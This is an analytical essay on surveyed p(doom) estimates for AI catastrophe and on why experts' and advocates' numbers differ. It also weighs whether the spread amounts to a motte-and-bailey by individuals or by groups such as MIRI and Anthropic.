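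Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to spend an evening hearing why everyone will die are not a representative sample, and the assumption that nobody restrains the companies probably raised the estimates further. The result is still relevant because about half of this audience worked outside academia and very few of them can have worked at MIRI, a small institute in Berkeley. By 2026 a critic could no longer assume that someone with a p(doom) of 70% belonged to MIRI.

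In October 2023, the best-known survey of AI researchers in general, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On the version of the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates. Of all respondents, 68% thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. So roughly a third of the sample was hopeful overall and had a moderate estimate or higher. Much has happened in AI since 2023, so these figures can't establish what researchers believe today, but they do show that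 moderate estimates were common among people who had never campaigned about the risk.

More recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict the future. It repeatedly surveys the same panel of several hundred scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff to track how their answers change (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from 339 experts. Most of the questions concerned topics such as electricity use, scores on mathematics tests and how many people will use AI for companionship. On questions where experts could give a range, 51% of the total variation came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty.

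Those percentages resemble the split in Bensinger's data, but they measure something else. Bensinger asked each person for one number, so his figures don't show how unsure that person was. Murphy and colleagues asked for a range, and found that a typical expert's own uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement between experts. If the same holds for extinction, and nobody has shown that it does, it would be too simple to describe the dispute as one between people sure of 10% and people sure of 90%. They also found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, whereas in Bensinger's data, working at MIRI strongly predicted a person's answer.

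In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about catastrophe, which it defined as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. For 2050, the figures are 1% and 5%.

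Because these are medians, we can't tell from them how much the experts disagreed. But they reveal one way in which people who agree about the danger can report different numbers. Suppose that two forecasters both accept the 2% and the 10%, and that for simplicity they ignore anything between slow and rapid progress. The one who thinks rapid progress 90% likely should report 9.2%, and the one who thinks it 10% likely should report 2.8%. Their p(doom)s differ by a factor of three, although they would give the same answer to anyone who asked how dangerous rapid progress is. (The format of a question can matter more than that: *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes a case in which it moved a median extinction estimate from 5% to one in 15 million.)

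### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together specialists in various risks and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. In April and May 2023, the Institute recruited 22 people who were far apart on AI risk and had them work together to find out why they disagreed.

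In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups were asked to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds. Neither side moved far toward the other. The participants expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

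The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A sceptic who gave a figure of 0.12% for this century could still see a substantial risk in the longer term. Much of the disagreement about 2100 was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and how bad it would be.

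The Institute picked these people because they disagreed, so the gap between their estimates is weak evidence of how far apart two randomly chosen experts would be. But the gap persisted through weeks of work with informed opponents. If people were only choosing numbers to suit different audiences, that work should have led some of them to change their estimates. It seems more likely that they hold these estimates sincerely and weigh the same evidence differently, as defenders of the different-people reply claim.

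### What the spread costs

Wider disagreement among advocates makes it easier to believe that nobody has switched positions, but harder to believe that any of them knows the answer. An advocate who points to estimates from 2% to 98% to defend the movement against the charge of oscillation can't then cite "the experts" in support of one figure in that range.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that an insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, and that a physicist can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory. Nobody can do either for superintelligence. That leaves personal judgement, which we normally trust when the person has a record of judging similar cases well, but there are no similar cases. On this view, estimates differ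 widely because people have no shared method for making them.

Even a long track record may not show which of two low estimates is more accurate. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, another gives 0.1% to each, and none of the disasters happens. The probability of that outcome is about 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. So a hundred cases without a disaster favour the lower estimate by a factor of only about two and a half. Human extinction has no such series of cases, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

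Narayanan does not reject forecasts about AI altogether. He co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* with 22 others, and it sets out to replace bold claims with precise forecasts that events can prove wrong. Experts can disagree widely about such a forecast without making it meaningless. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave less than 30%. The question has a deadline and a reasonably clear test, so events can show which group was closer. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't discredit p(doom) figures, and the critics' argument has to rest on the lack of past cases and of any method for calculating the risk.

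The critics are right that the spread prevents us from treating any one figure as a measurement. It does not follow that we should act as though the figure were zero. Imagine a minister who has heard both sides of the Institute's collaboration and trusts the sceptics nine times as much as the concerned experts. A weighted average of their estimates is

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

She might prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, as some forecasters do, because a single high estimate can dominate an ordinary average. That gives her about 0.2%. The choice between two respectable formulas has changed her answer by a factor of ten, which supports the critics. But both answers are far above the one-in-a-million line, even though she sided heavily with the sceptics.

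The same objection applies to sceptics who give low numbers, because a figure of 0.12% is as much a matter of judgement as 20%. Superforecasters' record on elections and wars a year or so away is some evidence for their judgement, but predicting the behaviour of machines that do not exist yet is a very different task.

It is more useful to ask which decisions depend on such numbers. In Bensinger's survey, 41 of the 43 people who gave single figures put the neglected-research risk at 5% or more, but only nine put it above 50%. If a measure is worth taking at 5%, such as paying for more safety research, the disagreement between MIRI and FHI hardly matters, and an advocate can cite nearly everyone in the sample. If a measure is worth taking only when doom is more likely than not, about a fifth of them support the advocate's estimate, and the advocate needs to argue for the higher number. People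 will disagree about how high the risk must be to justify a given policy. Someone could hold that 5% is plenty to justify a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and the survey results are compatible with that view. But the advocate then has to say so and defend a halt at 5%, instead of relying on colleagues' near certainty when it helps the case.

### No standard argument to answer

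Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make a different complaint, that there is no standard argument to respond to. They chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as their target because Yudkowsky is the community's best-known figure. Their difficulty is real, since a critic can spend months on a reply to the book and then hear from a reader who puts the risk at 10% and never believed the book's argument.

Several advocates have written down arguments specific enough for a critic to dispute. Because Carlsmith put a probability on each of his premises, Soares could say which ones he disputed, and anyone who reads both knows what they would have to settle. A critic who doubts the risk can respond to Carlsmith in the same way. No single argument binds every advocate, but the same is true of most political causes, and their opponents answer the best version they can find.

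Advocates' arguments also overlap more than their probabilities do. Almost every story in which humanity loses control of AI requires systems that pursue their own goals and that people cannot simply switch off. Those are among the statements Field found at the centre of his two clusters. Proof that advanced AI will remain a tool would weaken the case for 5% as much as the case for 95%. But a critic who shows only that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident gives moderate advocates no reason to change their minds, because they already thought so.

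Having several arguments isn't necessarily evasive. Suppose two fire inspectors visit a hotel, and one worries about the wiring while the other worries about the kitchen. The owner can't dismiss them both just for lacking a standard theory of how the hotel will burn down. Each has made a claim that an electrician or a cook could check. But she can fairly complain if she replaces all the wiring and the first inspector starts talking about the kitchen without lowering his estimate of the fire risk.

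Advocates can guard against that complaint by saying in advance how much of their estimate rests on each argument. If someone's 20% estimate consists of 15 points from AI systems seeking power and 5 points from people misusing them, refuting the power-seeking argument should lower the estimate to about 5%, and critics can hold the advocate to that. Few advocates publish such a breakdown. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether an estimate rests on many independent dangers or would stay the same whatever critics proved.

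## When one person gives several numbers

Most of these surveys recorded a single estimate from each person, so they can't show whether anyone would have given a different number to a different listener. A critic might try to show that an advocate does this by quoting two different numbers from them. But people often have good reasons to give several numbers, even when they haven't changed their minds.

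### Why a consistent person's numbers vary

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2040, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. The 50% is a *conditional estimate*, a probability that assumes something else happens first. Her overall estimate of catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. She can honestly give one interviewer the 50% and another the 20%. But if she told a third that her overall estimate was 5%, she would contradict herself, because her first two estimates imply 20%.

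A conditional estimate can easily look like a change of position. In 2023, commentators credited Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, with a p(doom) of 10 to 20%. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, Axios quoted him as expecting that we will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if we build it without more robust alignment, in which case most people could die. Side by side, the two statements look like a moderate estimate and a high-probability claim. But if he thought there was a 25% chance of somebody building superintelligence that way, and a 60% chance of catastrophe if they did, his overall estimate would be 15%. (Those inputs are invented. He may also have become more worried over three years, and the two statements can't show whether he did.)

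Campaigners have a particular reason to prefer conditional estimates, because they want to make the condition false. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. A campaigner could answer 70% on that assumption, but also think there is a 50% chance that governments will step in and that the risk would fall to 10% if they did. Her overall estimate would then be 40%, and it would drop further if her warnings made governments more likely to act.

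Probabilities also depend on the deadline. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe varied with both the deadline and the assumed speed of progress.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who held the median view throughout could truthfully give any of these six answers, and the highest is 125 times the lowest. A listener also cannot work out the risk by one date from the risk by another using simple proportion, because the yearly risk is not constant. In the rapid scenario, the figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050, but about 0.1% a year in the fifty years after that.

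People who collect p(doom) figures often lose these details. The campaign group PauseAI warns on its *List of p(doom) values* that the people listed use different definitions and often give no time horizon.

The choice of event can change an estimate as much as the choice of date. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. Extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so nobody should give it the higher probability, but the size of the gap varies. The catastrophe figure is about three times the extinction figure for experts and nine times for superforecasters, so a journalist who knows only someone's catastrophe estimate can't work out their extinction estimate.

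People also change their minds. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. He is quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His odds went from about 4 to 1 against doom to at least 4 to 1 in favour. To justify that change, he needed to see evidence in those two years that was at least sixteen times as likely if doom was coming as if it wasn't. A critic can reasonably doubt that he did. But Hendrycks gave the old number along with the new one, which made it clear that he had revised his estimate and didn't hold both. Carlsmith did much the same when he added a dated note to his report raising his 5% to over 10%.

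A survey about AI's importance, though not about doom, suggests that it is fairly ordinary for an advocate's estimate to change between one year's interview and the next. In mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. It repeated the question nine months later. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more. The average expert's forecast rose by only 0.2 of a level, because many of the changes cancelled out.

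### Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, is a harder case because he has held two estimates at the same time. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he joked that it was somewhere between zero and 100%. According to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he added only that it was "not inconceivable". In a 2024 video, he said that he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He thought 10 to 20% was plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

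Hinton's figure above 50% is his own impression, based only on the arguments and evidence he has examined himself. His 10 to 20% is adjusted for what others think. Both can be sincere. If equally well-informed colleagues reach a much lower number than you do, their disagreement is some evidence that you have made a mistake. Hinton did not explain how he made the adjustment, but its size is plausible. If his own impression was 50% and his colleagues' was 5%, averaging the logarithms of the odds with equal weight would give 19%.

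Adjusting an estimate for other people's opinions is sensible for someone who has to make a decision, but it causes problems when everyone publishes only the adjusted figure. Suppose Hinton lowers his estimate because his colleagues are less worried, and they then raise theirs because he is more worried. Their published numbers move closer together, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Someone who averages those numbers counts the same opinions several times.

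Listeners can also mistake one kind of figure for the other. TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes Hinton as agreeing with Elon Musk that there is "a 10 to 20 percent chance that these things will take over", which he called "just a wild guess". Readers would naturally take this as his own impression. Hinton has also applied the range to different events. Here it refers to AI taking over, but in late 2024 he gave the same range for human extinction within three decades, and Axios also reports it as an estimate of extinction. Unless a takeover would certainly kill everyone, and soon, extinction should get the lower number. An advocate can therefore be inconsistent by giving the same number for two different events, though the difference may be too small to matter for a wild guess.

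The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a similar confusion when it asked its panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. The Institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but a panellist could think rapid progress likely and still expect most of the panel to say it hadn't happened. The Institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel.

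### How much the question matters

An advocate's number might also change because two interviewers worded their questions differently. The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked each participant one of three questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment. They also asked participants to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

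| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Share of 100% given to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The question about losing control should have produced a lower figure than the first one, because loss of control is only one way that AI could cause human extinction. AI could also help terrorists to build a weapon, for example. Yet both the median and the mean were higher. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had also shown a gap in the same direction. Perhaps describing a specific way for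 things to go wrong made disaster easier to imagine. Some participants may instead have taken the loss of control as given and estimated how likely extinction would then be.

Each participant saw only one of those three questions, so none could contradict themselves across them. But nearly everyone both answered one of them and divided up the 100%. Weighted by the number of answers, the means for the three direct questions average about 16.6%, almost twice the 9% that largely the same people gave to extremely bad outcomes. The question that produced the 9% assumed human-level AI would exist, which should, if anything, have raised the answers. Some participants may have regarded permanent disempowerment as bad but not extremely bad, which would explain part of the difference. Dividing up 100% probably also lowered the answers, because it forces people to leave room for good outcomes. The medians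 were nearly the same, so most of the difference must have come from people who gave high answers.

Members of the public can change their answers much more when the question is asked differently. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's research director describes an experiment with several hundred people recruited online. When the Institute asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. It then gave the same people about ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike (about one in 300,000), and asked them for the probability again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

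The researchers had changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came with it. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One suspected that the odds format alone would have a large effect, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. A follow-up suggests that the examples had at least some effect. When the Institute removed the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest number left. They may have meant that extinction from AI was as unlikely as anything on the list, without having a particular probability in mind.

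The tiny figures are not necessarily the true ones. In Rodriguez and Harris, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, which is closer to the actual figure of around one in 50,000. But we have no statistics on extinction from AI to check those estimates against.

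It is unclear how far any of this applies to advocates. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the Institute had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting under the announcement, expected their answers to change less, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so more thought did not bring their estimates closer to one in 30 million. A change of wording could explain why an advocate's estimate doubled between two interviews, but probably not why it fell from 50% to one in a million.

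Words such as "small" are even less reliable than numbers. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. Asked whether she put the chance at zero, she replied, in his paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." An advocate who talks about "even a small chance" in one speech and 15% in another may have meant the same probability both times.

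### What would count as switching

A critic can fairly accuse a speaker of switching if the evidence shows that the speaker changed the number or the argument to suit the audience or to escape a challenge, while still talking about the same event, under the same conditions and over the same period. The statements should also be close enough in time that an honest change of mind is unlikely.

The definition has to cover arguments as well as numbers, because someone can oscillate without changing their p(doom). An advocate who puts doom at 90% can fairly tell a doubter that even a 1% chance would justify action. But she is oscillating if she switches to the 1% argument whenever somebody asks her to defend the 90%, and then goes back to asserting 90%.

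Several advocates have given different numbers without contradicting themselves. Soares accepted Carlsmith's 5% only as a floor, and gave his own much higher figures in the same document. Hendrycks announced that he had revised his estimate. Christiano made his estimates in different years and attached different conditions to them.

Hinton comes closer. He said that he holds back his higher number because other people disagree with it, so audiences who hear only the 10 to 20% don't learn what he makes of the arguments. That is a good reason for him to label his figures. But he gave both numbers to the same audience, explained why he prefers the lower one, and has since repeated it in different settings. A critic who accuses him of oscillating would need to show him using the figure above 50% to press for a policy and then falling back on 10 to 20% when challenged, and none of these statements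 shows that.

This evidence doesn't rule out that some advocates contradict themselves. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of what named advocates tell different audiences. The known statements are mostly those that journalists and forum users found interesting, and a quotation usually leaves out the question before it and the challenge after it. An advocate could regularly switch between the two framings on podcasts and in private meetings without anyone having compared the remarks. The second premise of the different-people reply, that no one speaker moves between the framings, is therefore unproven, and so is the accusation that some do.

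*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament materially moved the other side's views during four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments. Pressure from sceptics also failed to close the gap in the smaller collaboration of 2023. Karger did tell Rodriguez and Harris that on one question in the tournament the gap shrank from about 5.5 to 2.5 percentage points, while the higher estimate stayed about ten times the lower. These figures imply that the higher estimate fell from about 6% to just under 3%. Some specialists may have changed their minds, but about half of them dropped out, so the median could have fallen without anyone lowering their estimate. The setting was also quite unlike politics, because the participants were competing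 for prizes online and had no need to win over a senator or a television audience.

### Did estimates rise to suit the argument?

Some critics make this accusation about advocates in general. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum observed that p(doom) estimates tended to rise after people had widely dismissed arguments of the form "there could be 10³⁵ future humans, so even if p(doom) is really low...". Critics suspect that advocates raised their estimates because appeals to an enormous future no longer persuaded people. Another contributor, who was more sympathetic to the movement, also thought its biggest change had been to emphasise that the probability is not minuscule.

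But AI itself changed in the same years. Language models began to do things that many researchers had not expected so soon, so a person who had thought dangerous AI was a century away had reason to reconsider. The critic on the forum granted this, and also that some people had held high estimates all along, but thought that researchers could have drawn the opposite conclusion. Companies were getting near-human writing out of systems with no agency, which might make it less tempting to build machines with goals of their own. The critic also saw an awkward incentive for people who say that we underestimate the risk of doom, because they are asking for resources now and don't expect to survive to get credit if they are right.

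The timing alone is weak evidence, because both explanations predict a rise. Suppose a critic begins with 20% confidence that advocates raised their estimates to suit the argument. If a rise was 90% likely on that theory, and 60% likely if advocates were only responding to progress in AI, seeing a rise should increase the critic's confidence to only about 27%. This assumes that estimates did rise.

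Whether the estimates rose depends on whose we look at. Bostrom had already put the chance of existential disaster from all causes at 25% or more in 2002, a year before he published his calculation about the vast number of future minds. Bensinger's survey found medians of 20% and 30% in 2021, before ChatGPT made language models famous. One commenter on *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* was surprised that these were roughly the fourth highest of about fifteen estimates published up to then. That could mean estimates were rising, but Bensinger had written to people who worked on the problem, and they would probably have given high answers in earlier years too.

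AI researchers in general are a useful comparison, because most of them had no argument to defend. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of their survey report, write that the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. The median was 5% again in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, while the researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved earlier by between 13 and 48 years, depending on the question. So they noticed the progress, but as a group they did not conclude that it made catastrophe more likely. This counts against the claim that the new evidence obviously called for a higher p(doom). It doesn't show that advocates were insincere, because people with different views about alignment can reasonably draw different lessons from faster progress. The figures also stop in 2023, and the Axios report describes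 dramatic changes in what AI can do within the past year.

The average estimate can rise even when nobody changes their mind. If ten advocates all put the risk at 10%, and ten newcomers join the debate because they are alarmed and each say 50%, the average triples to 30%. Anyone who compared the two averages would think that advocates had raised their estimates, although the original ten had not changed theirs. Hendrycks certainly raised his estimate, but a general claim about motives would need dated histories of many people's estimates.

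### How to find out

Researchers could settle most of this by following named people over time. They would choose perhaps forty advocates in advance, to avoid selecting people already suspected of switching, and collect everything each had said about the risk in interviews, testimony, talks and posts. For each statement they would record the event, the conditions, the deadline, whether the number was the speaker's own impression or an adjusted view, and the exact question that prompted it. They would also record the audience and whether anybody had challenged the speaker. The people coding the numbers and arguments should not know who the audience was, because they might otherwise find the pattern they expected.

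The analysis would compare each speaker's estimates with one another, allowing for the date and the wording of the question. If an advocate's estimate rose from 10% to 40% over three years with every audience, that would look like a change of mind. If she told economists 10% and activists 40% in the same month, she would seem to be adjusting her number to the audience. Small differences would be hard to detect for any one person. If a speaker's odds normally varied by a factor of about two between statements, then with ten statements to each of two audiences, the researchers could reliably detect only a shift that nearly doubled the odds, such as from 10% to 17%.

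The researchers would need to treat arguments more carefully than numbers, because a single appeal to the stakes proves nothing. They would find the moments when somebody asked a speaker for evidence that catastrophe is likely, and count how often the speaker gave reasons, admitted the number was a guess, or talked only about the stakes.

The researchers should apply the same process to sceptics. Somebody who dismisses the risk in a newspaper column might concede in a seminar that it isn't zero, and might also have honest reasons for saying both. If sceptics' statements varied as much as advocates' do, the variation would be a common habit of public argument, and critics could no longer present it as a particular failing of people who warn about AI.

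## Whether a group can contradict itself when no member does

Even if such a study found no advocate who switches between probabilities, a critic could still say that the movement contradicts itself. Those who attribute the inconsistency to different people holding different views would answer that two weather forecasters who disagree have not contradicted themselves. That is true of independent forecasters, but less obviously true of two who work for the same weather service.

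### How a crowd comes to look like one person

*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation*, a LessWrong post, describes an online discussion with twelve participants. Three argue for a bold claim, four argue for a safe one, and the other five defend slightly different versions of one or the other. Anyone who argues against all twelve will feel that a single opponent keeps retreating, though each participant may have reached a view independently and kept to it. You can ask one or two opponents exactly what they mean and hold them to it, but this doesn't work with twelve because nobody can make them all agree on an answer.

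In 2023 the LessWrong writer Screwtape named this pattern the *mob and bailey* and illustrated it with a conversation about tautologies. Amy doubts that tautologies are useful. Bob politely explains that they help him organise his thoughts, then insults her for not understanding them, so he seems to be playing motte and bailey. Screwtape then repeats the conversation with the rude lines given to a third speaker, Bella, and the inconsistency disappears. Screwtape advises people in Amy's position to pick one person and ignore everyone else until they have found out what that person believes.

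People online call this mistake the *Goomba fallacy*. Heddwen Newton, who writes the language blog English in Progress, traces the name to a picture of Goombas, the mushroom-shaped enemies in the Super Mario games, that went viral in March 2024. She also mentions that a Reddit user suggested calling it the "Muhammad Wang fallacy". Muhammad is the world's most common first name and Wang its most common surname, but it doesn't follow that Muhammad Wang is the most common full name. Similarly, many people on a forum can think doom is likely and many others can think it is unlikely, without anyone thinking both.

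The inference from a contradictory group to contradictory members is sound only when both opinions are so common that some members must have expressed both. If 60% of a forum's members have said that doom is more likely than not, and 60% have said that it is less likely than not, at least 20% have said both. High estimates of AI risk were far less common than that in Bensinger's survey.

A group can even appear to retreat under pressure when no member has. In a forum of 100 people, 30 might think doom is nearly certain and 70 might put it at 10%. If one of the 30 writes an alarming post, a critic demands evidence, and each of the other members is equally likely to reply first, then about 70% of the time the first reply will come from someone who puts doom at 10%, which the critic could mistake for a retreat. Something like this happened to Matthew in the *AI Doomerism in 1879* thread.

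Critics can exploit the same confusion. Scott Alexander's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) describes motte and bailey as the mirror image of the *weak man*, which means attacking an opponent who is real, unlike a straw man, but unrepresentative and easy to refute. Motte and bailey replaces a weak position with a strong one to make it easier to defend, while a weak man replaces a strong position with a weak one to make it easier to attack. An atheist debating the Pope would be using a weak man if he attacked religion by refuting the few believers who want to kill gay people.

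When people argue about a whole movement, a critic may attack an estimate of 99% and an advocate may respond by defending 10%. The critic can then complain of a motte and bailey, and the advocate can complain of a weak man. Alexander recommends arguing about a specific proposition instead of a vague cause. If the two argued about "AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100", they might discover that they both reject it.

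### Shackel's objection

Shackel accepts part of this defence. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he explains that a fallacy is an invalid argument, so a critic needs a single argument to fault. Statements by different people do not form a single argument. But he coined "motte and bailey" for a kind of doctrine, and a doctrine is a body of claims. His original paper, excerpted in Quotables' *motte bailey argumentative definitions* (2018), describes a doctrine with a defensible but fairly dull core, surrounded by exciting claims that are hard to defend. People commit a fallacy when they exploit such a doctrine, most crudely by offering arguments for the core as if they supported the rest.

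Shackel thinks that once people declare that they adhere to a doctrine, a critic can fault them even if no individual ever moves between its bold claims and its safe ones. He wants to expose believers who advance the bold claims "under the cover provided by others" who defend the safe ones.

Another of Screwtape's scenes shows how such cover works, although Screwtape wrote it to make the opposite point, that an organisation is not a person. An official has called in Bob, now vice-president of a college Tautology Club, about the club's bad behaviour. Bob replies that one member has a perfect record, another has won a commendation and a third sits on the boards of several charities. All of this is true, but the official wants to talk about the club's president, who interrupted a class and spray-painted the club's slogan on the professor. The well-behaved members have done nothing wrong, but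 Bob is at fault for using their good conduct to avoid discussing the president's.

An advocate who believes doom is nearly certain would be doing the same if he responded to a request for evidence by saying that Ord, a careful philosopher, takes the risk seriously, and then went back to saying that doom is nearly certain. He has never stated a lower number himself, so a critic who looked only for changes in his estimate would find none.

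Shackel's objection requires a doctrine that both kinds of speaker hold, and it is hard to identify one in the case of AI. The doctrine can't include both "catastrophe is more likely than not" and "the chance is about one in ten", because nobody could consistently believe both. Ord rejects the first claim, but he shares with Yudkowsky the vaguer belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe and that preventing one should be a priority. If concern about AI risk is a doctrine, this belief is its core, and some adherents add near certainty. A critic can object when those adherents treat wide agreement on the core as support for near certainty, but that objection doesn't apply to Ord.

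Shackel also describes a motte and bailey doctrine as one that survives only because its defenders systematically move back and forth. The high-probability claim probably does not depend on this. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book defending it, and they would presumably still believe it if every moderate advocate fell silent.

### An institute, a campaign and a crowd

Whether people have declared their adherence to anything also depends on how their group is organised. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit explains how a group can have attitudes of its own. The simplest way is for members to authorise a spokesperson and then act as that person's statements require. Those statements settle what the group thinks, as a judge's ruling settles a case, rather than reporting what most members believe. Pettit contrasts such groups with strangers on a beach who form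 a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing organises them to do so in other circumstances, so there is no answer to what the group would have done had the child been stuck on a crumbling cliff.

MIRI is organised enough to have views in this sense. In a strategy update written by its chief executive, MIRI (2024) said alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and set itself the goal of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Later that year, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy that made policymakers its main audience. If one MIRI spokesperson told policymakers that the institute considers extinction very likely, and another told a newspaper that the institute considers it a remote possibility, MIRI would have contradicted itself, even if each spokesperson was sincere and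 had never said anything else.

The strategy update keeps to the bold position and states it openly, adding that even the policy work seems very unlikely to save us, though every other plan seems worse. In a footnote, MIRI also printed a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, who argued for keeping a substantial focus on research. She disagreed about priorities, not about the size of the risk, but the footnote shows that an organisation can take a position without pretending that all its staff agree.

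MIRI's employees do not necessarily all share its official pessimism. The update describes them as people who share "a loose set of intuitions", and MIRI says that it doesn't want to build much more than that into its identity. Those who answered Bensinger's survey disagreed widely. Yet in *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a member of the alignment community writes that "they think doom is ~99% likely". MIRI published the words "very unlikely" as its own view, so a critic can hold it to them, but not to a colleague's guess at a number.

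It is less clear who speaks for Anthropic. According to Axios, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but offered the estimate of over 10% as his own view. Many people treated his post as a communications blunder or as marketing by the company, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. "We" might have meant Anthropic, its safety researchers or people who worry about AI in general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 25%. The two numbers may not conflict, but a reader can't tell from them what Anthropic believes without knowing which of the two men, if either, was speaking for the company.

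The supporters of a campaign, like the people on the beach, often have no way to form a shared view. *Mottes and baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong post, discusses the Superintelligence Statement, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. People can support a prohibition without expecting superintelligence to kill everyone, and the supporters have no procedure for adopting a shared p(doom), so the campaign doesn't have one. However, its organisers decide which claims appear next to the supporters' names.

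A commenter under that post thought organisers should make use of this. The commenter recommended telling television viewers that people they like oppose building superintelligence, and also that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all, usually without dwelling on the fact that some of those people don't believe the second claim. The commenter thought it would be wrong to state falsely that they do. This is very close to the strategy Shackel describes, and the commenter called it "mild motte-and-bailey". A single comment can't show that any campaign has followed the advice, but it does show that someone could favour the strategy without intending to lie.

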